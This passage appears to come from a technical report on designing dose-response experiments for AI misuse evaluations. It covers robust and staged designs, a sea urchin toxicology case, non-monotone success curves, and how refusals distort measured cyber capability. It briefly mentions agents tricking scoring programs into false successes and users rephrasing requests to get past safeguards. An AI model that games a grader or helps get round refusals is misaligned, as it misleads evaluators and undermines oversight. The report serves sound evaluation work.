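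recorded rate = (1 − γ) × p + γ × (1 − p)

With γ at 2%, a true rate of 50% is still recorded as 50% and 20% is recorded as 21%, but 1% is recorded as 3%. On a logistic curve with a slope of 1, the level with a recorded rate of 20% is less than 0.1 levels below the true ED20, but the level with a recorded rate of 5% is about half a level below the true ED5. METR's earlier post describes a similar problem at high success rates, where every model's estimated 99% horizon is zero if broken tasks cap success at 98%.

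Wiens's design minimises the worst damage that these errors could do, within limits set in advance. In log-odds, the departure at level x is ψ(x). With n trials, the limits are

sum of ψ(x)² over all levels ≤ τ₁² / n

γ ≤ τ₂ / √n

The constants τ₁ and τ₂ express how large the errors might be. For a fixed budget these are just two numbers. In Wiens's main simulations, with 200 trials, the second limit allows about 7% of labels to be wrong. The design then minimises a weighted sum:

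(1 − ν₁ − ν₂) × variance + ν₁ × worst bias from a wrong curve + ν₂ × worst bias from wrong labels

Larger values of ν₁ and ν₂ protect more against bias and less against random error. In the extreme case where only bias matters, the number of trials at each level of a logistic curve should be proportional to 1 / (p(1 − p)), the reciprocal of the information in a trial. On the scale from 0 to 10 with an ED50 of 5 and a slope of 1, that puts 61% of the trials at levels 0 and 10 and fewer than 1% at the ED50. Such a design is good for discovering that the formula fails at the ends, but poor for estimating a threshold. Wiens calls it impractical, and sensible weights are well short of this extreme.

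The evidence supports adapting the design more strongly than it supports the minimax criterion. In one of Wiens's examples, the curve had six parameters, and the simulated experiments started with 20 trials and continued to 200. When all later trials were chosen using estimates from the first 20, the typical error of the fitted logistic curve was between 40 and 94 on Wiens's scale. Updating the estimates after every trial reduced the error more than twentyfold, to between 1.5 and 1.8. Adaptive designs with no guard against bias were at the upper end of that range. Those with a strong guard against both kinds of bias were at the lower end, with about a sixth less error. With only two parameters, the first 20 trials would be less misleading, so updating would help less.

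A second example used data on the age at which girls in Warsaw had their first period, a fact that people sometimes misreport. The designs again had 200 trials, but nominal 90% intervals contained the true value only 63% to 84% of the time. The intervals didn't account for the bias, which robust levels reduce but don't remove. An evaluator who uses such a design should therefore refit the data with other plausible curves and report how much the estimated threshold changes.

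Wiens's model of labelling errors assumes the same error rate at every level and in both directions, but errors in AI evaluations are often lopsided. CyberGym, for instance, counted the discovery of a new flaw as a failure, while an agent that tricks the scoring program produces a false success. Checking the labels directly is usually better than designing the experiment to tolerate errors. METR already does this for its time horizons, using software to flag suspicious runs and having several people review them. In an evaluation with few trials, another grader can check every success at the low levels, where successes are few and each one affects the estimated threshold most.

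### When adapting helps

Adding stages doesn't make up for relying on a single estimate. In *Application of adaptive c-optimal design for benchmark dose estimation*, Barron and Kim (2025) simulated animal experiments that estimate the dose causing a small increase in harm. A locally optimal design, which assumes the latest estimate is correct, was not robust even with four phases. A Bayesian design, which averages over plausible parameter values, was more robust with two phases than with one, but four phases were not necessarily better than two. Since every phase takes time, Barron and Kim recommend the two-phase Bayesian design.

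The failure may occur because a bad early estimate places the next batch of trials at uninformative levels, so the next estimate is not much better. Averaging prevents this by placing some of the new trials at levels that would be informative if the estimate were wrong.

Adapting can also make a good design worse. Bornkamp and colleagues compared starting designs that put many patients on placebo and near the true threshold with designs that put few there. Interim analyses substantially improved the designs with few patients at those doses, but they improved none of the better starting designs and made some worse, because the later allocations followed random noise in the interim results. Adapting helps less when responses are noisier, and single successes and failures are very noisy.

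For most evaluations with human participants, this evidence favours changing the levels once after the search, choosing the new ones by averaging over several parameter values and two or three curves. A second change is worth considering only when trials are quick. If the evaluator has good reason to trust the first guess, such as a full curve from an almost identical task the month before, a fixed design at four or five well-chosen levels may do as well and is much easier to run. Nearly all of these comparisons come from simulations, in which the researchers decide how wrong the curve can be, so experiments on real organisms, such as sea urchins, are a valuable further test.

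## What happened when a staged robust design was tried in a laboratory

Cui, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Failure of Optimal Design Theory?*, tried a staged robust design on sea urchin embryos. They compared three calculated designs with the doses that the laboratory's toxicologist had picked from experience. The toxicologist's doses scored best every time on the usual measure of overall precision. A larger problem was that the embryos' estimated sensitivity to the chemical changed about tenfold between summer and December, and the new doses had been chosen for the summer's embryos.

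### From nine summer days to a second stage

The laboratory keeps fertilised eggs in flasks of sea water, adds a different dose of a chemical to each flask, and later examines the embryos under a microscope. Each embryo is normal, radialised, or dead or delayed. A radialised embryo has lost its distinct left and right sides and is symmetrical around its centre. The threshold of interest was the RD50, the lowest dose at which half of the embryos are radialised.

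The scheme adapts a procedure that Wang, Yang and colleagues had tested only in simulation, in *Two-Stage Experimental Design for Dose–Response Modeling in Toxicology Studies* (2013). In 100 simulated experiments with 20 responses in each stage, the procedure's lower limits for a harmful dose were closer to the truth and less variable than those from a traditional design of the same size. But Wang and colleagues warned that the procedure assumes no systematic change between the stages, an assumption they thought reasonable when the same people test similar animals over a fairly short period.

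The sea urchin version has four steps:

1. Run the first stage over several days, at doses the toxicologist chooses.
2. Pick the formula that fits best and estimate its parameters for each day, which gives several sets of nominal values.
3. Reserve fixed shares of the second stage for a zero dose and a very high dose.
4. Choose the remaining doses to maximise the average of a design criterion over all the sets, counting the information from both stages.

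The first stage took nine days between June and August 2022 and covered 8,163 embryos. The toxicologist used four to nine doses a day, always including zero, with roughly equal numbers of embryos at each. The best of five candidate formulas was a pair of logistic curves with a common slope:

log-odds of being normal = β₁ − αx

log-odds of not being dead or delayed = β₂ − αx

Here x is ln(dose + 1), a logarithmic scale that can include a zero dose. For the whole summer, β₁ was 2.506, β₂ was 7.800 and α was 0.979. The RD50 was at x = 2.580, a dose of about 12.

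The nine sets of nominal values probably offer less protection than nine separate daily fits would. Cui and colleagues describe them as separate fits to each day, but the ninth set matches the fit for the whole summer to three decimal places, so the sets look cumulative, each adding one more day's data to the days before. If so, they leave out much of the day-to-day variation that the averaging was supposed to guard against.

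### One criterion for two aims

The team wanted precise estimates of both the whole curve and the RD50. For the summer curve, the D-optimal design puts a third of the embryos at each of three doses, about 6, 161 and 4,392. It is only 37% as efficient for the RD50 as the c-optimal design, which puts every embryo at a dose of 12. But three parameters can't be estimated from one dose, so the team combined the two criteria into a score:

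score = λ × ln(det M) / 3 − (1 − λ) × ln(variance of the RD50)

M is the information matrix, and the 3 is the number of parameters. The weight λ was 0.5, so the two aims counted equally. Maximising the score is then the same as maximising the product of the D-efficiency and the efficiency for the RD50, so a design that is useless for either aim can't be chosen. The best compromise for the summer curve puts 65% of the embryos at a dose of 9 and splits the rest between doses of 60 and 4,290. It is 80% efficient for estimating the parameters and 75% for estimating the RD50.

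In December 2022, the laboratory tested this compromise with a control group added. That design relied on a single set of nominal values, so it was not yet robust. The two robust designs, which averaged over all nine sets, followed in early 2024. One used the D-criterion alone and the other used the mixed score.

| Design | Dates | Embryos | Doses, with shares of the embryos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | June–August 2022 | 8,163 | Varied by day, from 0 up to 30,000 |
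| December | December 2022 | 2,070 | About half at 9, the rest at 0, 60 and 4,290 |
| Robust D-optimal | January–April 2024 | 889 | 0 (22.5%), 14 (14.5%), 55 (11%), 683 (15%), 4,808 (14%), 10,000 (22.5%) |
| Robust mixed | January–April 2024 | 927 | 0 (21.5%), 5 (20%), 25 (30.5%), 989 (3%), 3,727 (3%), 10,000 (21.5%) |

The zero dose shows how embryos develop without the chemical, and the team added the 10,000 dose to be sure of seeing all of them die. Together these doses took up more than 40% of each robust design. An earlier paper from the same group, *A model-based approach to designing developmental toxicology experiments using sea urchin embryos* (Collins, Cui and colleagues, 2022), had recommended treating an optimal design as a guide, changing it to meet practical needs, and checking that its efficiency stays at around 80% or more. The robust D-optimal design meets that threshold.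 With the planned shares, it is about 89% as efficient as the best possible design for the summer curve. One reason is that the fitted curve is not flat at the top dose, where it predicts that only 77% of embryos will be dead or delayed.

The calculation was based on a second stage as large as the first, but in the laboratory each robust design received only about a ninth as many embryos. The published curves for 2024 also use only the second-stage embryos, so the study never tested an estimate that combines both stages.

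### The toxicologist's doses held up

Cui and colleagues then calculated how efficient each design would be if the estimates from each of the four datasets were correct. In the table, the first figure is the D-efficiency and the second is the efficiency for the RD50. Both are relative to the best of the four designs and adjusted for sample size.

| Estimates taken as true | Conventional | December | Robust D-optimal | Robust mixed |
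|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2022 | 100% / 53% | 88% / 100% | 94% / 37% | 85% / 62% |
| December 2022 | 100% / 77% | 83% / 80% | 99% / 76% | 95% / 100% |
| 2024, robust D-optimal | 100% / 56% | 88% / 100% | 92% / 38% | 82% / 58% |
| 2024, robust mixed | 100% / 60% | 94% / 100% | 90% / 45% | 86% / 70% |

The conventional design has the highest D-efficiency in every row, even though the robust D-optimal design was meant to maximise it. The robust design is never more than 10% behind.

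The team's favoured explanation, a genetic shift in the animals, can't account for the first row, because these efficiencies come from a formula and that row uses the same summer estimates that the designers had. Part of the reason may be that the robust design was meant to complement the summer data, but the table shows its efficiency without them. The table may also contain an error, or the embryos may have been divided among the doses differently from the plan. Recalculating the first row with the planned shares puts the robust D-optimal design about 3% ahead of the conventional one.

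The conventional design also left little room for improvement. The December design was 77% as D-efficient as the best possible design for the summer curve and 88% as D-efficient as the conventional one, so the conventional design must have been about 87% efficient. Even perfect knowledge of the curve would have reduced the number of embryos needed by only about 13%. The toxicologist had covered the whole curve rather well by varying the doses widely over nine days.

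The result is quite different for the RD50. If the summer estimates are true, the conventional design needs nearly twice as many embryos as the December design for the same precision. The robust D-optimal design is the worst of the four in every row. An evaluator who mainly wants a threshold should therefore give weight to that threshold in the criterion, as the mixed score does.

### A threshold that moved between seasons

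The December embryos appeared to be far more sensitive than the summer ones.

| Dataset | RD50 on the scale ln(dose + 1) | Standard error | RD50 as a dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2022 | 2.580 | 0.089 | 12 |
| December 2022 | 0.780 | 0.149 | 1.2 |
| 2024, robust D-optimal | 2.650 | 0.154 | 13 |
| 2024, robust mixed | 2.955 | 0.123 | 18 |

The drop from summer to December is 1.8 units, about ten times its standard error. The true uncertainty is larger than this standard error because embryos that share a flask or parents are not independent, but it would have to be about five times as large for chance to plausibly explain the drop.

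The exact size of the change is much less certain. In December the laboratory tested no dose between 0 and 9, so the RD50 estimate of 1.2 depends on the formula, and Cui and colleagues acknowledge that the curve fitted badly. On that curve, about 36% of embryos would be abnormal without any chemical, compared with about 8% on the summer curve. If the December RD50 was 4, which is possible because no nearby doses were tested, the change was threefold. Some increase in sensitivity still seems likely. At a dose of 9, which the laboratory gave to about half of the December embryos, the December curve puts 73% of embryos in the radialised class, compared with 44% on the summer curve.

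The team uses "genetic shift" to mean a change in the population's genetic make-up, perhaps in response to its environment. They did not measure any genes, and a lasting change is hard to reconcile with the 2024 results, which were close to the summer results again. (The 2024 curve parameters imply RD50s of about 19 and 16, rather than the reported 13 and 18, but these are also far above December's.) A simpler genetic explanation would be that the December eggs happened to come from more sensitive parents.

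The parents' living conditions are another possibility. Miroglio, Soro and colleagues (2025), in *Rearing Sea Urchins to Promote ‘Ready-to-Spawn’ Conditions for Ecotoxicological Surveys*, spent two years testing the embryos of a Mediterranean species with copper. The concentration that harmed half of the embryos ranged from 37 to 55 micrograms per litre when the parents were wild, and from 17 to 41 when they lived in an aquarium. Embryos from aquarium parents became more sensitive over time, and resembled those from wild parents for only about the first five months. Captivity can therefore move a threshold without any genetic change. But the highest and lowest values differ by a factor of only about three, so a tenfold change would be unusually large.

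### What the change did to the gain from better doses

Under the summer estimates, the December design should have cut the variance of the RD50 by 47% compared with the conventional design, for the same number of embryos. Under the December estimates, the reduction was only 4%, because the embryos had changed and the chosen doses had lost nearly all of their benefit.

Averaging over several sets of nominal values helped somewhat. Under the December estimates, the robust mixed design had the lowest variance for the RD50, 23% below the conventional design's. But December's estimate of the RD50 fell outside the range of the nine summer sets, which ran from doses of about 3 to 12. The team knew that estimate by 2024 but calculated the robust designs from the summer data alone. They could easily have improved the designs by adding the December values.

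A similar change would be just as damaging in the earlier forty-trial example, where the ED50 was 5 and the slope was 1. Suppose the first stage identifies that curve perfectly, but the ED50 falls by 1.8 levels before the second stage. At 3.46 and 6.54, the levels that were D-optimal for the original curve, the chances of success become 56% and 97%, and the D-efficiency falls from 100% to 62%. Spreading the trials evenly over the eleven whole-number levels would be 66% efficient, without using the first stage's results.

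If the curve has moved, the first-stage threshold is wrong for the second stage, which is a bigger problem than the loss of precision. More first-stage trials would only make the wrong number look more certain. At the summer's RD50, the dose estimated to radialise 50% of embryos, the December curve predicts that 77% will be radialised.

The control group and the top dose do little to reveal such a change in the embryos' sensitivity. Control embryos receive none of the chemical, and greater sensitivity makes no difference at a dose that already kills every embryo. A middle dose repeated in every batch would show a change directly, but moving the doses to their calculated optimum at each stage tends to remove such repeats. Of the middle doses in the robust designs, only the dose of 5 exactly matched a summer dose, and the toxicologist had used it on just one day.

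### How much weight the study can bear

The study can't separate the effect of a design from the effect of its date, because each design ran in a different period or on its own group of embryos. A better comparison would divide eggs from the same parents among the designs on the same day, and repeat this with many batches. Nobody knows the embryos' true RD50, so the errors in the designs' estimates can't be measured directly. Wang and colleagues had chosen simulation for these reasons.

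The reported standard errors don't show which design was best. The groups range from 889 to 8,163 embryos, and correcting for size isn't enough to make the errors comparable. The variance behind the efficiency table implies a standard error of about 0.04 for the summer RD50, less than half the reported 0.089. The robust mixed design also had smaller standard errors than the robust D-optimal design for all three parameters, which surprised the team, but the two sets of errors are for different fitted curves. On the same curve, the robust D-optimal design is more efficient in every row of the table.

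The abstract is more favourable than the results. It claims improved statistical efficiency, but according to the introduction, estimates from optimal designs often fail to beat those from conventional ones. The paper's simulations, which use a different model of a drug's benefits and side effects, are also described too favourably. The text calls two-stage designs generally better, but in the example it cites, the one-stage design does better, with a D-criterion value of 8.332 against 8.413 for two stages (lower is better). This is unsurprising because the calculation treats the curve as known, so a second stage can't make up for an evenly spread first one. Five evenly spaced doses scored 8.605, so even here the best design would save only about 7% of the trials.

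Drift is also a concern in medical trials that shift patients towards the treatments that seem to be working, because these trials depend on early results still holding later. *Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials*, a 2023 review, describes changes over time as a major barrier to such trials, because these changes can bias estimates and produce false positives. A 2025 review, *Response adaptive randomisation in clinical trials*, found that researchers often discussed the problem, but that none of the trials that had finished recruiting had accounted for it.

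## When more help does not bring more success

A larger dose did more harm to the sea urchins even though their sensitivity changed with the season. More help from an AI system, by contrast, doesn't always bring more success, but every method described so far assumes that it does. A search rule raises the level of help after a failure because success should be more likely at a higher level. A logistic curve with a positive slope can only rise as the level increases. The ED20 is a single level only if the curve crosses 20% once.

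*Using Limited Trial Evidence to Credibly Choose Treatment Dosage* (2023) assumes that each patient has a threshold dose, and that treatment works at that dose and every higher one. In a misuse evaluation, this would mean that anyone who succeeds with a few hints also succeeds with more. The methods in this report need only the weaker assumption that the average success rate never falls as help increases, which can be true even if extra help confuses some people.

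Assuming that more help never lowers the success rate saves many trials. If 14 out of 14 trials fail at one level of help, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the success rate there is below 20%. Under this assumption, the same conclusion holds for every lower level without further trials. Without it, each level needs its own 14 trials, so 40 trials are enough for only two levels.

### A search that settles on the wrong crossing

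Suppose success rises, falls and rises again, perhaps because the model refuses the more explicit requests in the middle of the scale.

| Level of help | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 1% | 5% | 25% | 40% | 20% | 5% | 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |

The curve rises through 20% between levels 1 and 2, falls back through it at level 4, and rises through it again at level 7. An evaluator looking for the ED20 uses the k-in-a-row rule, moving up after three straight failures and down after any success. If the search starts at level 5, it has about a 90% chance of reaching level 8 before it tries level 3. In that case, it moves back and forth around level 7, and the evaluator reports a threshold of about 7 without having seen the 40% success rate at level 3. A search that starts at level 2 will probably stay near the lowest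 crossing. Neither search can settle at level 4, because the rule tends to move up from just above it and down from just below it.

More data don't solve the problem if the evaluator fits the wrong kind of curve. With a very large number of trials spread evenly over the eleven levels, the best-fitting logistic curve has an ED20 of 4.2 and predicts 13% success at level 3. A more flexible monotone fit, which averages neighbouring levels wherever the success rate falls, does even worse, because it gives levels 2 to 6 a common rate of 19% and puts the threshold at level 7.

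A bump in the success rate can also produce the overlap between successes and failures that a staged design expects from random variation. If an attempt succeeds at level 3 and others fail at levels 5 and 6, the design would end its search and fit a shallow curve.

### Six systems and three levels of hints

One cyber benchmark seems at first to contain a real reversal. *AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested six AI systems on 110 vulnerabilities in 15 real web applications. Like CyberGym, it gave the agent more information at each level. At level 0, the agent received only the application's address. Level 1 added the locations of the vulnerabilities, and level 2 added the type of each one. The agent had 150 steps and at most two hours per application, and a program checked whether each reported attack had worked. The table gives the percentage of vulnerabilities that each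 system exploited at each level.

| Model | One run | Average of three runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 19.1 / 36.4 / 31.8 | 16.1 / 32.1 / 33.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 16.4 / 24.5 / 29.1 | 14.5 / 20.6 / 23.9 |
| GLM-5.1 | 11.8 / 12.7 / 17.3 | 8.2 / 14.8 / 14.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 10.0 / 12.7 / 13.6 | 8.2 / 14.5 / 20.6 |
| Qwen-3.7-Max | 10.9 / 26.4 / 12.7 | 12.4 / 21.5 / 20.0 |
| Kimi-2.6 | 3.6 / 12.7 / 9.1 | 3.0 / 12.1 / 10.0 |

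In the single runs, three of the six systems did worse when they also knew the type of vulnerability. Qwen-3.7-Max lost more than half of its successes. To see whether chance could explain this, treat the 110 results at each level as independent. The standard error of the difference between two rates is then

√(p₁(1 − p₁)/110 + p₂(1 − p₂)/110)

For GPT-5.5, the fall is 4.5 percentage points with a standard error of 6.4, so it is no evidence of a reversal. For Qwen-3.7-Max, the fall is 13.6 points with a standard error of 5.3, which looks convincing because a difference that large would arise by chance only about 1% of the time.

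There are two reasons to doubt that figure. First, the results are not independent, because one attempt covers all the vulnerabilities in an application, about seven on average. If results within an application had a correlation of 0.2, the standard error would rise to about 7.9 points, and the fall would no longer be statistically significant. Second, Qwen's fall is the largest of twelve changes from one level to the next. Even if the hints had no effect, at least one of the twelve would show a fall this extreme about 6% of the time.

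Averaged over three runs, GPT-5.5's fall becomes a rise of 0.9 points, and Qwen's fall shrinks from 13.6 points to 1.5. If the single run is one of the three, then in the other two Qwen rose on average from 19.1% to 23.6% and GPT-5.5 from 30.0% to 33.6%. All of GPT-5.5's apparent reversal and about nine tenths of Qwen's therefore look like noise. A small reversal is still possible, because the 95% interval for Qwen's change runs from a fall of about 8 points to a rise of about 5, even when all the results are treated as independent.

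Whether success rises or falls with more help also depends on the scoring. If a vulnerability counts as solved when any of three runs succeeds, then between levels 1 and 2 Qwen's success rate rises from 33.6% to 41.8%, while GPT-5.5's falls from 47.3% to 43.6%.

The clearer finding is that the second hint added little. The first raised every system's three-run average, by a mean of 8.9 points, and the second added only 1.1. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of finding the vulnerable pages. GPT-5.5 found 35% of the vulnerabilities two interactions from the starting page, but only 11% of those six away. Even when an agent knows where to look, knowing the type of vulnerability doesn't guarantee a working attack.

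The pattern was different on the benchmark's other track, where agents try to spread through eight simulated company networks. Level 1 adds a map of the network, and level 2 adds specific weaknesses. The map changed the best-of-three success rate by 0.00% on average. Three systems did as well as before, one gained what appears to be three targets out of 41, and two lost three between them. Level 2 then raised the rate by 13.4 points. An evaluator who stopped at level 1 would have concluded that information makes no difference.

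These averages also leave out 12 runs in which Claude Opus 4.7 refused to continue. Liu and colleagues give the same count of refusals for level 0 as for all levels together, so the refusals probably all happened at level 0, which had 24 runs. With the refused runs left out, the map appears to lower Claude's average success from 15.0% to 10.6%. Counting them as failures would lower the level 0 average to about 7.5%, if the refused runs were otherwise typical, and the map would then appear to help.

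### Refusals that depend on the level

A refusal is a response in its own right, and its frequency can change with the level of help. If r(x) is the share of runs refused at level x and s(x) is the success rate among the rest, then

p(x) = (1 − r(x)) × s(x)

Suppose a more detailed prompt raises s from 30% to 45% but also raises refusals from 10% to 50%. Overall success falls from 27% to 22.5%, even though the extra detail helps whenever the model does not refuse.

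In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) found a case in which the dose is the model's capability. They gave three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 the same 39 Cybench exercises, three times each. They repeated the test after OpenAI verified their account for security work.

| Version | Success before verification | Runs refused | Success in the remaining runs | Success after verification |
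|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luna | 79.5% | 10 of 117 | 87% | 72.6% |
| Terra | 65.8% | 39 of 117 | 99% | 85.5% |
| Sol | 9.4% | 106 of 117 | 100% | 87.2% |

Sol looks almost harmless before verification but is the strongest of the three after it. Kassianik and colleagues caution that the date and OpenAI's systems may also have changed between the tests, so verification may not explain the whole difference. Removing the refused runs isn't a good substitute for a test without refusals, because it gives Terra and Sol nearly perfect scores, well above what they achieved later. One reason is that the researchers counted a run as refused only if it had also failed, so removing refused runs removes only failures.

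Small changes of wording can have a similar effect. Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, examined 2,390 requests that students had made to three 2024 models while defending computers in a competition. The models refused 30.5% of requests containing words associated with attacks and 11.2% of the others. They also refused more often when students said they had permission (21.8% against 11.6%), and they refused 50.0% of requests with both features. Requests that mention permission may differ in other ways, but when the researchers rewrote the refused ones without that statement, the group's refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. An evaluator who adds reassuring context along with each hint could therefore see success fall because of the context rather than the hints.

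Newer models can be just as sensitive to presentation. In *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents*, Jones, Dziemian and colleagues (2026) gave eight models web-security tasks in several settings. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused every task in one setting and none in two others, while GPT-5.2 refused 100%, 62% or 13% of tasks, depending on the setting.

*MobileCybench* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) varied the information directly, but its evidence is weaker. It tested five agents on 13 Android applications, with and without the source code. The code raised the success rates of the three agents that never visibly refused by 4 to 8 percentage points. It made no difference to the success rates of the two Claude agents, which refused in 25.0% and 42.4% of their runs. Refusals may have cancelled out the benefit, but each success rate rests on only 25 combinations of application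 and attack setting, so a gain of 8 points is two more successes. Unlike AgentCyberRange, this benchmark kept refused runs in the score, and 11 of the 66 refused runs were successes because the agent had already saved a working attack or carried on after refusing.

An evaluator should record refusals separately and report both p(x) and r(x). The overall rate, p(x), describes what a user with that prompt would experience, but it may understate the danger from a persistent user who rephrases the request. In the biology study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of participants with model access gave no sign of difficulty getting past the safeguards. If the developer can provide a version that doesn't refuse, testing it at the same levels shows how much of a downturn comes from refusals.

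### Hints that distract and advice that misleads

Extra information can also lower success when the model cooperates fully. The most direct evidence comes from mathematics. In *Hint Tuning*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) gave a model increasingly long portions of worked reasoning from another model of the same size that normally writes out much more reasoning. After first succeeding on a problem, the model kept succeeding with longer hints on only 25–32% of problems. On the rest, it failed again with some longer hints, and Fan and colleagues suggest that the added passages sometimes distracted it.

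Chance must account for part of this. If a model had a 90% chance of success at each of the ten hint lengths after its first success, it would succeed at all ten only 35% of the time. But the researchers also found that the success rate over many problems fluctuated as hints grew longer. Their hints were successive pieces of another model's reasoning, which can include false starts. An evaluator who writes each hint carefully should therefore see less fluctuation.

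A hint may also narrow the search. In the MobileCybench tests, agents found seven vulnerabilities only when they had the source code, but two others only when they didn't. Perhaps the code drew their attention away from those two, although with so few runs they may have missed them by chance.

More explicit instructions may not improve performance. *Sanzaru* (2026), a benchmark unrelated to misuse, tests whether teams of agents can work out how to communicate. It has three levels of hints, from abstract principles to a prescribed procedure. In a test with GPT-5.6 Luna, the agents did no better with any of the hints than with none. All three levels express the same principles, so a more explicit hint isn't necessarily a larger dose of useful help.

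The danger with human participants is that they trust wrong advice. On the virology task where the control group in Zhang and colleagues' study scored slightly higher, participants with models got slightly worse over time, while they improved on most other tasks. Across the whole study, participants with models who said they were completely certain averaged only about 0.45 in accuracy. Notebooks from Active Site's laboratory trial also recorded failures that followed bad advice from models.

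But Zhang and colleagues found that people who deferred more to the models tended to do better, and people in the control group who felt certain were even less accurate, at about 0.35. More advice should therefore reduce success mainly on tasks where the model is often wrong and the user can't tell. Neither study shows success rising and then falling as help increases, because each compared only two conditions.

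### Hormesis and other reversals in toxicology

Toxicologists have argued for decades about hormesis, in which a small dose of a harmful substance stimulates an organism and a large dose damages it. *Modeling Effective Dosages in Hormetic Dose-Response Studies* says researchers long suspected that such results were outliers, especially when only one dose showed the effect. Many now accept the effect as real and reproducible. Its measured size depends partly on which doses experimenters test. According to the review *Hormesis*, the stimulation usually reaches at most 30–60%, at a dose 10 to 20 times below the threshold for harm. Experiments with a single dose below the threshold typically found a peak of only about 20%.

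Placing several levels below the threshold is useful for AI too, but the curve has a different shape. In hormesis, harm falls below the control before rising above it, so it passes a limit set above the control at only one level. The example with eleven levels is more dangerous because the first rise already exceeds the limit. The cause is also less stable in AI, because a developer can change when a model refuses between versions, while hormesis is a property of the organism.

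A closer parallel is the downturn at high doses in some laboratory tests for mutations, where the substance may poison the cells before they can show mutations. *Claiming trend in toxicological and pharmacological dose-response studies* (2020) describes a way to handle this. The toxicologist treats each dose in turn as the possible peak, ignores the doses above it, and tests for a rise up to that point. The strongest result counts as evidence after a correction for running several tests. This suits a misuse evaluation because a fall at high levels can't hide a rise at lower ones.

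### Checking below the estimated threshold

The simplest protection is to reserve some trials for levels far from the current estimate. Suppose the search in the example has settled near level 7, and the evaluator has fitted a curve with 20% success at level 7 and 50% at level 8. If that curve were right, eight reserved trials, two at each of levels 1 to 4, would have only about a 1% chance of producing any success. With the true rates, the chance is 88%. Setting aside eight of forty trials raises the standard error of the threshold by at most about 12%, which is a small loss of precision for finding a 40% success rate that the search missed.

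If some people succeed without AI, one success at a low level of help proves little, so the evaluator has to compare success rates across levels. A monotonicity test measures how much better the data fit when the rate can fall as help increases than when it can't. To judge whether the improvement could be due to chance, the evaluator can simulate many experiments from the monotone fit, in which the rate never falls, and count how often they show an improvement at least as large.

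Tests for a reversal have little power in small studies. If 4 of 10 trials succeed at one level and 1 of 10 at the next, an exact test gives a 15% chance of a fall at least that large when the true rates are equal. Detecting a true fall from 40% to 5% with 80% power takes about 20 trials at each level, and detecting a fall from 25% to 20% takes about 900. A test that finds no reversal in 40 trials therefore does not show that the curve is monotone.

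The evaluator should therefore show a monotone fit and an unconstrained one side by side. The monotone fit is often better when a reversal is noise. For example, averaging Qwen's single-run results for levels 1 and 2 of AgentCyberRange gives a common rate of 19.5%, close to the three-run averages of 21.5% and 20.0%. But the monotone fit can be badly wrong if the reversal is real, as it was in the eleven-level example.

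*Evaluating Bias Reduction Methods in Binary Emax Model for Reliable Dose-Response Estimation* (2025) compared monotone and quadratic fits in 200 simulated experiments, each with 600 successes or failures at six doses. The true curve rose and then fell. The monotone fit gave stable estimates but often put the ED50 above the highest dose. The quadratic fit, with log-odds a₀ + a₁x + a₂x², recovered the peak and predicted better at high doses. Its peak is at −a₁/(2a₂), which Collins and colleagues suggest as a design target when an experimenter suspects hormesis. (The study's printed coefficients, 0.12 and −0.015, put the peak at a dose of 4 rather than the stated 40, so the second is probably a misprint for −0.0015.) A quadratic can turn only once, so it cannot fit a curve that rises, falls and rises again. To detect such a curve, the evaluator should also plot the raw success rate at each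 level with its interval.

If the two fits disagree about the threshold, the evaluator should use the lowest level at which risk exceeds the limit. The earlier definitions already specified the lowest level, which makes no difference on a monotone curve but here puts the threshold between levels 1 and 2 instead of at 7. This is sensible even when higher levels are safer on average, because an attacker with more help can often ignore some of it. Someone with access at level 6 could ask only the questions allowed at level 3 and have a 40% chance of success. The argument is weaker for a user who can't tell good advice from bad, but a rule about access has to cover more capable users too.

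Choosing the lowest level that appears to exceed the limit can also produce false alarms. Suppose five levels each have a true success rate of 10%, the limit is 20%, and the evaluator runs ten trials at each level. There is about a 30% chance that at least one level will show three or more successes and appear to exceed the limit. The evaluator should therefore run new trials at that level and judge it by those alone. If the budget doesn't allow this, the evaluator can provisionally treat the level as unsafe and state that the evidence is preliminary.

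## When trials are neither independent nor stable

In AI evaluations, runs often share a task, agents may share information, and the system may change between stages. The calculations so far have mostly assumed otherwise, treating each trial as an independent result from one fixed curve. If extra trials at a suspicious level all use the same task, they provide less new evidence than they seem to.

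### Repeated runs on one task

Some tasks suit a model unusually well or badly, for reasons unrelated to the level of help, and every run on such a task shares that quirk. Runs that share a task form a cluster. Their similarity is the intraclass correlation ρ, which is the share of the variance in results that comes from differences between tasks. With n tasks and m runs of each, the formulas are

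design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

effective number of runs = nm / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

The design effect is the factor by which clustering raises the variance of an average. For 20 runs on one task with a correlation (ρ) of 0.1 between runs, it is 2.9, so the runs provide as much information as about 7 independent ones. Adding runs on the same task can never raise the equivalent number of independent runs above 1/ρ, which is 10 here.

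Even a small correlation between runs of the same item can substantially increase the number of runs needed. In *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026), a measured correlation of 0.077 with ten runs per item raised that number from 97 to 164 in each group. For agents, the correlation is often much higher. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, ran two OpenAI models 64 times on each question in GAIA, a test of multi-step work with tools. Among questions of the same difficulty level, the correlation ranged from 0.30 to 0.77. It was 0.63 for GPT-5 on the hardest level, so any number of runs on one of those questions would give no more information than 1.6 independent runs.

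The table shows what 20 runs at one level are worth when the evaluator divides them among different numbers of tasks.

| Tasks at the level | Runs of each | Effective runs if ρ = 0.1 | Effective runs if ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 6.9 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 10 | 10.5 | 3.6 |
| 5 | 4 | 15.4 | 8.0 |
| 10 | 2 | 18.2 | 13.3 |
| 20 | 1 | 20 | 20 |

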